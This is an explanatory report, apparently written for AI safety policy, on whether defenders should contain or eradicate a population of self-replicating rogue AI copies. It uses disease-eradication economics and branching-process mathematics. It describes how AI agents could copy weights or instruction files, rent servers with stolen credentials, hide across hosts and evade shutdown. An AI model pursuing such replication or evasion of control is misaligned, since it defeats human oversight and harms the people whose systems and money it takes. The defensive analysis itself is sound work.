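# Eradicating or containing a rogue AI population when one surviving copy can restart it

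## What would it mean to contain or to eradicate a rogue AI population?

A rogue AI population is a set of AI copies that run and multiply without the permission or control of any person or organisation. Researchers have already got AI systems to copy themselves between computers in tests, for instance in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Others have begun to ask what defenders (the companies, governments and security teams that would have to respond) could do if copies spread outside tests. Defenders could contain the population by keeping it small enough to do little harm, much as health services hold down influenza, or eradicate it by destroying every copy, as the world did with smallpox. The case for eradication is that one surviving copy might be enough to start the population again.

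"Rogue" describes a lack of control and implies nothing about motive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (programs that use an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions), describes rogue replication as one or a few agents becoming able to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, producing a population that outlives its original task. Some of its members may be copies that a company believes it has switched off. Such a population could be small and nearly harmless. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report in reserving "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and a dozen copies running a cryptocurrency scam from rented servers would fall well short of that.

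### What a copy consists of

A working copy of a modern AI agent has four parts: weights, software, instructions and memory, and computing power. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model responds to an input. The software runs the weights and includes an agent framework, which turns the model's output into actions such as running a command or opening a web page. The instructions and memory are mostly text describing what the agent is supposed to do, what character it has and what it has done so far. Computing power means processors, electricity and a network connection, which somebody has to pay for or the agent has to steal.

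*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts the mathematics of animal populations to AI. It counts a system as one member of the population only if it is active, has its model, memory, tools and computing power, and can help to add further members. A weights file copied to a new server does not count until the copy starts to work. A controller and its subagents count as one member if they act as one system. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in 2025, applies a similar standard. The agent under test has to set up the weights and an agent script on other machines, and the testers check whether the new copy can do the same task.

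Counting only active systems is sensible for working out how fast a population grows, but it leaves out dormant copies, which sit in storage and can start again later. A count of zero therefore doesn't show that the population is gone.

New members of the population also do not have to be exact copies. Crawley and Tanaka include cases where the population recruits an AI system that was already running for another purpose. Destroying "every copy" would then mean finding modified descendants and recruits as well as duplicates of the original.

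### Two kinds of replicator

A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself. The two main kinds of AI replicator differ in what has to move from one machine to the next.

A weight replicator runs its own model on the hardware it breaks into. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an AI worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help. The worm either carries its weights with it or downloads them again from a public website. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, had in mind cheap household devices such as off-brand television boxes. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, and to be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. When they wrote in October 2026, small models could not yet carry out the whole process reliably.

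An instruction replicator copies only the text that defines a particular agent, not the model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post by eggsyntax, describes this possibility for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular early that year. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. Everything else is either free to download or available as a service, including the model, which a company runs and the agent uses by sending it requests.

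In the post's harmless example, Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to a cloud provider. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login details to rent a virtual server, downloads the OpenClaw software onto it, copies its personality files across and starts the new instance. Two agents now run with the same character and apparent goals. The example becomes worrying if Alice stops paying attention, or if the second server belongs to a network that no one supervises.

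A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which would need more than nine days to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, while the 50 kilobytes would need a fraction of a second. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters, stored at the same precision, takes up about 18 gigabytes and would need four hours. A weight replicator that uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, can avoid the upload by fetching the file from a public site.

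Instruction replicators have little to copy, but they depend on other people's services, and each service gives defenders somewhere to intervene. A hosting company can close the server. The company that runs the model can refuse the agent's requests. Banks and card companies can cut off its money, and security researchers can look for flaws in the agent's framework. According to the post, these measures may have limited reach because agents can change model providers, hide among distributed hosts, or move to new cryptocurrency tokens faster than anyone can block the old ones. Against a weight replicator on hijacked hardware, defenders get no help from a model provider and may have no hosting account to close.

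For this reason the post treats weight replicators as a much more serious threat than instruction replicators, which it compares to computer viruses. It also assumes that a model able to copy its own weights would have to be so capable that it might take over in other ways. Zhou and Freeman's work weakens that assumption because it concerns small models. An instruction replicator can also become a weight replicator by switching from a company's model to an open-weight one on a machine it controls.

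### Containment, elimination and eradication

The terms for the defenders' choice come from public health. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three levels of success against an infectious disease in *Eradication versus control* (2004). Control means that public policy keeps infection below the level that would result if people only protected themselves. Elimination means that control is strong enough to prevent an epidemic in a given area, and eradication means elimination everywhere.

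Containment, the AI counterpart of Barrett's "control", means keeping an existing population below a tolerated size or level of harm without trying to remove it entirely. The baseline he describes has a fair counterpart in computing, where each company patches its own servers and each user protects their own accounts. Containment would add some common effort, such as shared detection or an agreement among cloud companies to close suspicious accounts. Elimination means removing the population from one region or network, though it may persist elsewhere. Eradication means removing every copy everywhere, including dormant ones, so that defence against that population can stop.

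Containment, as the alternative to eradication, is a lasting policy of living with a rogue population at a low level. AI researchers also use the word in two other senses. It often means keeping an AI system inside a test environment so that it cannot reach the outside world, where a rogue population already is. In incident response plans such as Gruetzemacher's, it means the emergency step of cutting an AI off from the infrastructure it needs, before removing it in a separate step.

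Barrett grants that containment, elimination and eradication lie in some sense on a continuum, but only eradication has to succeed everywhere at the same time. Its outcome therefore depends on the place with the least favourable conditions. In 2004, Barrett suggested that for polio this might be the Nigerian state of Kano. For an AI population it might be a hosting company that ignores complaints, a country that refuses to cooperate, or several million household devices whose makers no longer update them. Eradication also requires surveillance good enough to establish that nothing is left.

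Successful eradication ends the effort. Once a disease is gone, nobody needs to be vaccinated against it. The parallel with AI is only partial. Removing every copy of a rogue population would end the need to defend against that population, but somebody could build another if the open-weight model and agent framework behind it remained publicly available.

### The net growth rate

Whether any of these aims is within reach depends on a race between copying and removal. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. An agent tied to a single rented server is easy to stop, however much money it has, because the host can shut the server down. Once the agent can start replacements elsewhere, any one server becomes disposable, and what persists is a lineage of copies. The lineage survives partial shutdowns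 when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them. The difference between copies made and copies lost is the net growth rate. Losses from other causes belong in it too, such as a copy that runs out of money.

Suppose a population has 1,000 running copies. In an average month, every 100 copies produce 20 new ones and lose 15, so the population grows by 5% a month and reaches about 1,800 after a year. Now suppose instead that defenders raise the losses to 25 per 100 while copying continues at the same rate. The population then shrinks by 5% a month, and about 540 copies remain after a year. If the defenders then run out of money or patience and losses fall back to 15 per 100, the population returns to 1,000 in about thirteen months. If they instead keep losses at 25 per 100, the expected number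 of copies takes more than eleven years from the start to drop below one.

Crawley and Tanaka write the same idea as an equation:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

N is the number of active units, and τ is the average length of an attempt to add more. Each unit's attempt succeeds with probability q, and a successful attempt adds κ new units on average. Over the same period, a fraction μ of existing units disappears. The population grows when κq is greater than μ. In the example above, τ is one month. Before the defenders increase their efforts, κq is 0.20 and μ is 0.15, so the population grows.

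Whether the population grows or shrinks does not depend on its size, N. In this simple version of the model, ten copies grow at the same percentage rate as a thousand, so a campaign that removes 99% of the population and then lapses does little more than delay the problem. Barrett gives the same threshold for eliminating a disease, where policy has to bring the reproductive rate, the average number of new infections each infection causes, down to one.

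Qu and colleagues expect defenders to fail to meet that threshold in at least some places. They write that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence", meaning that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out. They reason that the agents can spread across providers and countries and pay in cryptocurrency. They do not estimate either rate, so their claim is a forecast about which would be higher.

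### The argument for eradication

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, brings together most of the materials for the argument. A system that could replicate reliably might spread across the world's infrastructure, hide, resist shutdown and go on improving, and copies that were better at avoiding detection would displace the rest. Set out in steps, the argument for eradication runs:

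1. A rogue AI population can grow without a useful bound. If there is a ceiling, it lies above the point where the harm becomes intolerable.
2. A few survivors, perhaps only one, can restore the population's capacity for harm.
3. The population improves over time, so it is more dangerous and harder to remove later than it is now.
4. Therefore tolerating the population is worse than the cost of removing it.

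Premise 1 leaves open what would stop the growth. Crawley and Tanaka's equation assumes a plentiful supply of computers, stolen credentials and recruitable systems, and they say that κ would have to vary with N if these became scarce. Harm also might not rise in proportion to the number of copies, since ten thousand competing for the same small frauds might do little more damage than one thousand.

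Premise 2 determines how much eradication adds to containment. If it holds, removing the last hundredth of the population matters about as much as removing all the rest; otherwise, reducing the population to a hundredth of its size would be nearly as good as eradicating it. Whether the premise holds depends on what a lone survivor can still obtain, including hardware, money and a model to run on, and on whether copies need one another. When Crawley and Tanaka let units collaborate, so that larger groups are more likely to break into new machines, they find that a small population can die out under the same conditions in which a large one grows.

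Premise 3 can come true if agents rewrite their own tools and strategies, if selection favours the copies that are hardest to find, or if an old set of instructions starts running on a newer model. Defenders also improve, often by using the same models, so the premise has to be about the gap between agents and defenders. Whether that gap grows or shrinks is an open question.

The conclusion in step 4 doesn't follow from the three premises, because it compares two policies and the premises describe only the dangers of one. Someone who accepts all three premises still has to ask whether defenders could find every copy, how much the search would harm people who depend on the same networks, and how much worse off everyone would be if the campaign failed.

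## When does it make sense to live with a threat instead of wiping it out?

Societies contain most threats that spread and eradicate very few. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013), in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, count only one human disease, smallpox, and one animal disease, the cattle plague rinderpest, as eradicated. Influenza comes back every winter, and health services vaccinate the people it is most likely to kill, treat those who fall ill and accept that it will keep circulating. Companies handle ordinary malware similarly. They patch software, filter email and restore infected machines from backups, but nobody tries to delete the last copy of every old computer virus.

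### The case for containment

Containment makes sense when the harm a threat can do is limited. Suppose a rogue AI population supported itself through small frauds and stole about the same amount every year. Society could treat the loss as a running expense, as shops treat theft. Defenders would increase their spending as long as each extra million dollars prevented more than a million dollars of harm. Some copies would still be running at that level of spending, and removing them would cost more than the harm it prevented.

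How many copies the defenders leave depends on how fast the effort of removal rises as fewer copies remain. In disease campaigns it usually rises steeply towards the end. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* reports that vaccinating a child against measles cost about $1 before health services tried to reach 90% of the population. Health officials put the cost for children in hard-to-reach groups at about $27 each in Ethiopia and $38 in Bangladesh. The extra money paid for travel to remote areas, persuading parents and keeping registers of missed children. Klepac and colleagues report a similar pattern for rabies in European wildlife, where oral vaccines greatly reduced cases but the final stage took disproportionately more effort.

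*The economics of malaria control and elimination*, a review of the research, treats this rising cost as one of the strongest arguments against elimination. Its extreme example is polio, for which it gives a cost of about $18 million per case averted in a year with 27 cases of the wild virus. That figure is misleadingly high because it divides the spending by the few cases still occurring, although the same money also prevents the many more that would follow if vaccination lapsed.

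Removing AI copies would probably follow the same curve. Copies on servers rented from large cloud companies would go first, because those companies answer complaints and can close an account in minutes. The remaining copies would be on hijacked household devices, on servers run by hosting companies that ignore complaints, or dormant in storage.

Engineers who can track down the last copies of a rogue AI could instead fix the weaknesses that both rogue AIs and human criminals exploit. Klepac and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in India, which spent about $2.5 billion of its own money on eliminating polio. They argue that part of that sum could have gone to clean water and sanitation, which would have prevented many other infections.

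Some studies that compare the two policies favour containment, at least on cost. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviewed 43 economic studies of eliminating or eradicating diseases, many of which looked only at the cost of elimination. One study of lymphatic filariasis (a parasitic disease that causes severe swelling) found control more cost-effective than elimination over ten years because curing the last few people cost so much. Another, on malaria in eight countries, put the chance that elimination would save money over 50 years at between 0% and 42%. Sicuri and colleagues add that this is no reason to reject malaria elimination. The estimate shows only that elimination would not pay for itself out of health budgets, and it leaves out the value of people not falling ill.

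### What eradication is worth against a stable threat

A simple calculation puts the avoided harm and the avoided cost of defence together. Let D be the damage the threat does each year under containment, c the yearly cost of containing it, and r the discount rate, the rate at which people count future money as worth less than money today. If neither D nor c ever changes, certain and permanent eradication saves D + c every year from now on. The present value of that saving, meaning what it is worth as a single sum today, is

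(D + c)/(1 + r) + (D + c)/(1 + r)² + … = (D + c)/r

If a rogue AI population causes $2 billion in damage a year and costs $1 billion a year to contain, the present cost of living with it indefinitely, at a discount rate of 5%, is $3 billion/0.05, or $60 billion. Defenders should be willing to pay up to that much to eradicate it. Counting only the damage gives $40 billion, which undervalues eradication by a third.

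No campaign is certain to succeed. If the chance of success is one half and a failed campaign leaves the threat unchanged, attempting eradication is worth $30 billion. It would be worth less if failure made the survivors harder to remove.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the defenders look. Only about $23 billion of the $60 billion comes in the first ten years, so a government with a ten-year horizon would refuse a $30 billion campaign even if success were guaranteed. This helps explain why the disease studies disagree. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, on guinea worm, found that whether eradication beats control depends largely on the time horizon, because the bill for control keeps growing. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis*, on river blindness in Africa, estimated that donated drugs and volunteers'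 unpaid time from 2013 to 2045 would be worth $3.7 billion under control and $2.1 billion under eradication.

Smallpox is the best case for eradication under this formula. Barrett puts the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year and the total international cost of the campaign at about $100 million. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are roughly 450 times that cost. The United States had already eliminated smallpox at home, so D was close to zero for Americans, but it still saved about $150 million a year by no longer vaccinating. Barrett calls the avoided cost of future vaccination a "dividend", which was worth about $5 billion to the United States alone, or fifty times the international cost of the campaign.

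### Why permanent high control is a poor choice

The formula takes the level of containment as given, but defenders can choose it. In *Optimal Disease Eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) worked out the best level of vaccination using a dynamic model, which follows a disease and the cost of fighting it over time. They assumed a fixed population size, a disease that does not evolve and a known cost for each level of vaccination. They found that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low rate of vaccination or eradication, and never a high rate kept up forever. Under some special conditions, the best policy is either to vaccinate nobody or to eradicate the disease.

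The result comes from a threshold. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R₀, each case leads to less than one new case on average and the disease dies out. For a disease with an R₀ of 5, the threshold is 80%. A country that holds immunity at 79% has few cases but has to keep vaccinating indefinitely. Holding it at 81% costs a little more each year, but if every other country does the same, vaccination can stop once the disease is gone.

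A simplified version with the same figures as before illustrates the choice. Light containment costs $1 billion a year and leaves $2 billion of damage. Intensive effort reduces the damage to almost nothing. Defenders can either sustain that effort forever, just short of eradication, or push slightly harder for ten years, eradicate the threat and stop. The table gives the present value of all costs and damage, in billions of dollars at a 5% discount rate.

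| Policy | If intensive effort costs 4 a year | If intensive effort costs 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Light containment for ever | 60 | 60 |
| Intensive containment for ever | 80 | 200 |
| Ten years of intensive effort, then eradication | 31 | 77 |

Intensive containment is never the cheapest policy, because eradication requires the same effort for only ten years instead of indefinitely. When intensive effort costs $4 billion a year, eradication is the cheapest policy, even against a threat that never grows or improves. At $10 billion a year, light containment is the cheapest. Eradication and light containment cost the same when intensive effort costs about $7.8 billion a year.

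Estimates for polio show that tight control of a disease can be expensive. Sicuri and colleagues summarise a 2007 study, which estimated that routine vaccination over 20 years would cost about $3.5 billion and leave some 200,000 people paralysed each year. Holding that number to about 1,500 a year could cost around $10 billion without eradicating polio.

Even if the threat itself stays the same, eradication may be worthwhile early on but not later. Barrett points out that a campaign against a newly emerged disease has to vaccinate fewer people than one against an established disease. Similarly, fifty AI copies on three cloud providers would be much easier to eradicate than a population spread over a million household devices.

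Other models give a different answer. *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026) examines the best policy for two regions that share an invasive species, and finds that the species never reaches zero at any finite date. In that model, removing invaders from a region is worthwhile only when

xλ > q′(0)

where x is the number of invaders there, λ is roughly the long-run value of having one fewer, and q′(0) is the cost of the first unit of effort. As the invaders become scarce, the left side tends to shrink while the right side stays the same, so at some point the effort stops being worth making.

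Both patterns have counterparts in computing. Patching a device resembles vaccination because it protects the device whether or not a copy reaches it. If defenders patched enough devices, a population that spread by breaking into them would die out without anyone having to find each copy. Taking down copies one at a time is more like hunting invaders, because copies get harder to find as fewer remain. Patching would do little against an agent that rents its servers with stolen money, so defenders would have to rely more on taking down its copies.

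### Which of the model's assumptions hold for AI

Barrett and Hoel's model has a fixed population, so a given amount of vaccination protects a given share of the people who could catch the disease, and the threshold stays fixed. By contrast, the number of computers that could host an AI copy keeps growing. A patched device can become vulnerable again when its owner installs new software or somebody finds another flaw, and an agent can rent a machine that did not exist the day before. By the time defenders have secured as many computers as they planned, they may need to secure more.

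The assumption that the disease does not evolve is false even for some diseases. Klepac and colleagues attribute the failure of the global malaria campaign of 1955 to 1969 mainly to parasites becoming resistant to the drugs and mosquitoes to the insecticides. If adaptation raises R₀ from 5 to 10, the share that defenders have to protect to end the outbreak rises from 80% to 90%. Protecting 85% would end the outbreak at the lower R₀ but only contain it at the higher one. An AI population could raise its R₀ this much by switching to a better model, which could also increase the damage D.

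Nobody knows the cost curve for AI either, because nobody has run a campaign against a rogue AI population. Barrett and Hoel's rule needs an estimate of what the last removals would cost, which is the number defenders would find hardest to guess. *Economic evaluation of disease elimination*, by Antillon, Huang and colleagues (2021), offers a way to decide under this kind of uncertainty. Their method compares the strategy that prevents the most illness for the money with one that is more likely to eliminate the disease by a set date, and shows decision-makers how much extra they would pay for the better chance. They applied it to sleeping sickness in three settings, using simulations of how the disease spreads. Defenders would need simulations of rogue AI that they had reason to trust before they could use the same method.

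This result depends on eradication being feasible. If defenders can't eradicate a population, or can but must never relax their efforts afterwards, the argument against permanent high control disappears, and heavy containment may be the best they can do. In the table, keeping up intensive effort after the last copy was gone would raise the cost of eradication to 80 or 200, the same as intensive containment, and light containment would be the best option in both columns.

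### Could defenders ever relax?

Even after a successful campaign against a disease, stopping vaccination to save money is risky. *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* (2013) warns that it means accepting a "possibly great risk of re-emergence". The number of people without immunity grows, and any source of infection that the campaign missed can start a larger outbreak than before. Rinderpest and foot-and-mouth disease both came back after countries stopped vaccinating too early, according to Klepac and colleagues. One country's choice can also endanger others. Barrett's *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* treats ending polio vaccination as a decision whose risks and rewards depend on what other countries do.

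Even after a rogue AI population was wiped out, somebody could build a new one from the same public models and software, or a different AI system could escape from another company, so most general defences would have to stay. Companies would still need to patch software, check who is renting their servers and look for stolen login details, as they already do because of human criminals. Eradication could end only the work aimed at that population, such as tracking its accounts, studying how its copies behave and coordinating takedowns across countries.

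This shrinks the dividend but may not eliminate it. Suppose defenders in the example spend $4 billion a year on a ten-year campaign and then continue to spend $1 billion a year, the cost of light containment. The total rises from $31 billion to about $43 billion, still less than $60 billion. Eradication can therefore pay even if defenders keep some measures in place, but only if they can scale back the intensive effort. Some governments similarly still keep stocks of smallpox vaccine in case of a deliberate release.

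New populations would do more damage to the case for eradication if they took the place of old ones. Klepac and colleagues mention the equivalent danger in disease, where a related pathogen could move into the niche that an eradicated one has left. Let ρ be the chance per year that a replacement appears and restores the old levels of damage and cost. The value of eradication then falls from (D + c)/r to about

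(D + c)/(r + ρ)

If a replacement appears once every ten years on average, ρ is 0.1 and eradication is worth $20 billion instead of $60 billion. If one appears every year on average, eradication is worth less than $3 billion, about the cost of living with the threat for one year. These figures assume that defenders can stop all spending until a replacement appears. If they must keep spending the full $1 billion a year, the values drop to about $13 billion and $2 billion.

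A removed AI population is likely to be replaced if populations compete for the same things. When the supply of vulnerable devices or easy fraud victims limits the harm, removing one population leaves more of them for the next. If each population instead did separate damage, a newcomer would not cancel the benefit of removing an older one. Eradication would then prevent the old population's $2 billion a year in damage, whatever else appeared. That saving is worth $40 billion even if spending on defence never fell.

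Slowing the arrival of new populations would therefore make it more worthwhile to eradicate an existing one. In the example, cutting replacements from one a year to one every ten years raises the value of eradication about sevenfold. If another population would soon replace the old one, eradication makes sense only if it takes few resources or if the old population is more dangerous than its replacement would be.

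## Can a single surviving copy really restart the population?

Eradication adds little to containment unless a few survivors, perhaps only one, can rebuild the population. Crawley and Tanaka's simple equation suggests they can, because in it ten copies grow at the same percentage rate as a thousand. But the equation tracks averages, and whether a single copy can restart the population depends heavily on luck. The copy might set up two more on its first day, or its host might close its account before it sets up any.

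### The chance that a lineage survives

Suppose each running copy makes new copies at an average rate of b per day and faces a loss rate of d per day. This is a linear birth-death process. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.1, a copy on average makes a new one every five days and lasts ten days.

Let q be the chance that the lineage of one copy, meaning the copy and all its descendants, eventually dies out. Consider what happens to that copy first. With probability d/(b + d) it disappears, and the lineage ends. With probability b/(b + d) it makes another copy, and the lineage then dies out only if the lineages of both copies do, which has probability q². So

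q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] q²

*Extinction in a branching process* (2012) uses the same reasoning for organisms that can have any number of offspring. If b is the rate of copying and d is the rate of loss, the equation for q has two solutions, 1 and d/b, and the smaller one is the chance of extinction. The lineage is therefore certain to die out if copying is no faster than loss. If copying is faster, the chance of extinction is d/b, a result that *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits to the statistician David Kendall.

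With n survivors, the population dies out only if all n lineages do. The chance that at least one lineage survives is therefore

1 − (d/b)ⁿ

*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) gives the same formula for epidemics, with 1/R₀ in place of d/b. During the 2014–2016 West African Ebola epidemic, researchers used the formula to estimate the chance of sustained transmission in Nigeria if the virus arrived there.

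The table applies the formula to two populations, one that gains copies twice as fast as it loses them and one that gains them 10% faster than it loses them.

| Copying rate b, per day | Loss rate d, per day | Survival chance from 1 copy | Survival chance from 10 copies | Copies needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 9% | 61% | 49 |

If copying is twice as fast as loss, an eradication campaign that leaves ten copies has almost certainly failed. If copying is only 10% faster than loss, a single survivor's lineage will probably die out without anyone finding it, and even with ten survivors there is a 39% chance that all their lineages die out.

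Whether a single copy restarts the population usually becomes clear early. If each copy replicates at a rate of 0.2 per day and is lost at a rate of 0.1 per day, half of all lineages that start from one copy die out, and about 97% of those do so within a month. Once a lineage has grown to a few dozen copies, chance alone is very unlikely to end it.

Whether a surviving copy restarts the population depends on the copying and loss rates after the campaign, when defenders have relaxed. If they instead kept the loss rate at 0.3 a day while copying stayed at 0.2, a lone running copy and its descendants would last only five or six days on average. Defenders who keep the loss rate that high for a few months after the last sighting can therefore eliminate running copies they never find.

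The formula assumes that lineages survive or fail independently. Thompson and colleagues state this assumption for diseases, but it could easily be false for AI. Ten copies that reach their model through one stolen account all stop when the provider closes it. If the ten always survive or fail together, the chance that any of them survives is no higher than it would be for a single copy.

Uneven copying also lowers a lone survivor's chances of restarting the population. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* (Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) models a virus that each infected person passes to 2.12 others on average. The simple formula gives a 47% chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. But a few people cause most Andes virus infections, and about half of those infected would infect nobody. In simulations with that pattern, over 70%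 of outbreaks died out within four months without any intervention. A rogue AI population could be just as uneven if most copies never managed to set up another and a few set up hundreds. A lone survivor would then probably be one of the unsuccessful copies. At the Andes virus's rates, though, there would still be about a 97% chance that at least one of ten survivors would restart the population.

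### How much time partial removal buys

If a lineage does survive, it can make up for heavy losses quickly. A population that doubles every T days and shrinks to a fraction f of its size needs

T × log₂(1/f)

days to recover. With a doubling time of five days, consistent with Zhou and Freeman's forecast for worms that carry small AI models, one copy becomes a million in 20 doublings, or about 100 days. Removing 99.9% of a million copies leaves 1,000, which need only about 50 days to become a million again.

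| Share of a million copies removed | Copies left | Recovery time if the population doubles every 5 days | Recovery time if it grows by 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 17 days | 4 years |
| 99% | 10,000 | 33 days | 8 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50 days | 12 years |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 100 days | 24 years |

Each tenfold reduction delays regrowth by the same amount of time, although the last ones probably take the most effort. To keep the faster population below a million, defenders would have to remove 99.9% of it every 50 days, or half of it every five days, for as long as it existed.

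The last column uses the growth rate from the report's earlier example of 1,000 copies. At that rate, the same 99.9% reduction sets the population back 12 years, which is long enough to fix many of the weaknesses it relies on. The claim that partial removal achieves little therefore applies only to fast-growing populations. It also assumes that the survivors grow as fast as the full population did.

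### Does AI have a minimum viable number?

Some animal populations cannot recover from a few survivors. Crawley and Tanaka trace the idea to a 1932 experiment in which the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than goldfish alone. Ecologists now call it an "Allee effect" when individuals do better as their numbers or density increase.

*Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a paper on polar bears, distinguishes strong from weak Allee effects. With a strong effect, a population shrinks once it falls below a threshold. With a weak effect, a small population grows more slowly than a large one but still grows, so a few survivors can recover. According to *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, eradicating a pest normally means removing every animal that could breed, but a population with a strong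 effect could die out on its own once it falls below its threshold.

Difficulty finding a mate, a common cause of Allee effects, doesn't apply to software, because a single AI copy doesn't need a mate to reproduce. A few mice missed by a poisoning campaign were enough to repopulate Gough Island in the South Atlantic, but a single male could not have done it.

Crawley and Tanaka find a different route to a threshold. In the version of their model with collaboration, all N members of the population work on one shared attempt to break into new machines. The chance of success is

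p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate of a group of size N_ref, and β measures how much extra members help. With κ (new units per existing unit after a success) and μ (the fraction lost) as before, the population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which happens above the size

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. The threshold is about 463 agents, or 1,714 if the agents duplicate some of each other's work. If defenders cut such a population from a million to 400 and kept up the other defences, they could stop looking for running copies, because the remaining ones would dwindle.

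But if the defenders relax and losses fall so that the population needs a success rate of only 15%, the threshold drops from 463 to about 82, and the 400 survivors begin to multiply again. The threshold also drops, to about 90, if agents become more capable and the group of 16 succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10%. It disappears when an agent working alone succeeds often enough to replace its losses.

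There is little evidence on how much adding agents helps. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results that OpenAI published for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model. On a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069. At those values, a team of 16 fails only 7% to 17% less often than a single agent. Each fit rests on three data points, and the agents were not trying to set up new copies. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a "toy theory" and do not know whether today's systems have such a threshold.

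Money could also set a minimum. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for an agent that pays its own way as

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C_op is what it spends on running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with both figures would save $32 a week towards a second server. A weight replicator on hijacked devices pays for none of this.

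Each copy has to meet the break-even condition however many others there are, so income sets a minimum number of copies only if they share costs. Suppose a fraud operation needs $700 a week for accounts and tools whatever its size, and each copy earns $100 a week more than its own running costs. The operation then needs seven copies to break even. But survivors face less competition for victims, so each might earn more than it did before the campaign. If all the copies had drawn on one cryptocurrency wallet, an arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, a lone survivor with the key would have the whole population's savings.

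Some copies need several machines. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 television boxes because no single box had enough memory for it. If defenders cleaned a random 20% of infected boxes, only about 3.5% of such 15-box groups would remain intact. Partial removal would thus disable a much larger share of groups than of boxes, unless the groups kept spare boxes or could download the missing pieces again. But one intact group would still be a complete copy that could make more.

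A true minimum population size could more plausibly arise because copies lose contact with one another. Copies that share discoveries can break into systems that none of them could break into alone. *The spread of non‐native species* describes how Allee effects can stop small groups from establishing themselves after they travel far from the main population. If defenders cut a thousand AI copies off from one another, each might similarly behave like a population of one. Unlike an animal, however, a copy can keep the tools and notes that a large group produced. A survivor with those files would lose the others' help but keep much of what they had learned, at least until defenders patched the flaws described in the files.

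A strong Allee effect in AI is therefore possible, but defenders would be unwise to count on one. It would have to come from tasks that a lone copy can't do even with everything the group left behind, and there would be fewer of those tasks each time the underlying model improved.

### Regaining numbers and regaining the capacity for harm

A population can regain its numbers without becoming as dangerous as it was. Thompson and colleagues make a similar distinction for disease. The formula for a lineage's survival gives the chance of a "major epidemic", one that outlasts its uncertain early stage, but such an epidemic may still be small enough for hospitals to manage. Thompson and colleagues also measure severity by the number of people infected at once, the total number infected and how long the outbreak lasts. An outbreak can be severe by one of these measures and less severe by another.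 Plague killed about 250 of the 350 people in the English village of Eyam in 1665 and 1666, although models suggest that no more than about 30 were infected at once.

One of their models also shows how a population can persist without ever becoming large. Infected hosts recover and can catch the disease again, and the infected share of all hosts levels off at 1 − 1/R₀. If 100,000 devices are vulnerable to an AI worm and R₀ is 2, the worm levels off at about 50,000 devices. If it needed a million machines to cause its most serious harm, such as overwhelming a country's networks, a surviving copy could restart the population repeatedly without ever causing that harm.

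Much of a rogue population's power may also come from things that do not grow back at the same rate as its numbers, such as stolen bank passwords, access to a hospital network or a store of cryptocurrency. If defenders change the passwords and freeze the money, the survivor has to acquire them again while it multiplies. But a lone copy that still has working access to a power company's control system may be able to do serious damage without multiplying at all.

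A surviving copy needs time to multiply before it can cause serious harm, which gives defenders a chance to respond. If the population doubles every five days, one copy becomes 1,000 after about 50 days and 100,000 after about 83. If defenders can detect the population at 1,000 copies and serious harm starts at 100,000, they have about 33 days to act. With good monitoring, missing a copy might therefore lead to another cleanup instead of a disaster.

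### Dormant copies

A sustained campaign works against running copies because they eventually fail or lose their hosts. A dormant copy sends no traffic, needs no income and takes up only a little storage, so its loss rate can be close to zero throughout the campaign.

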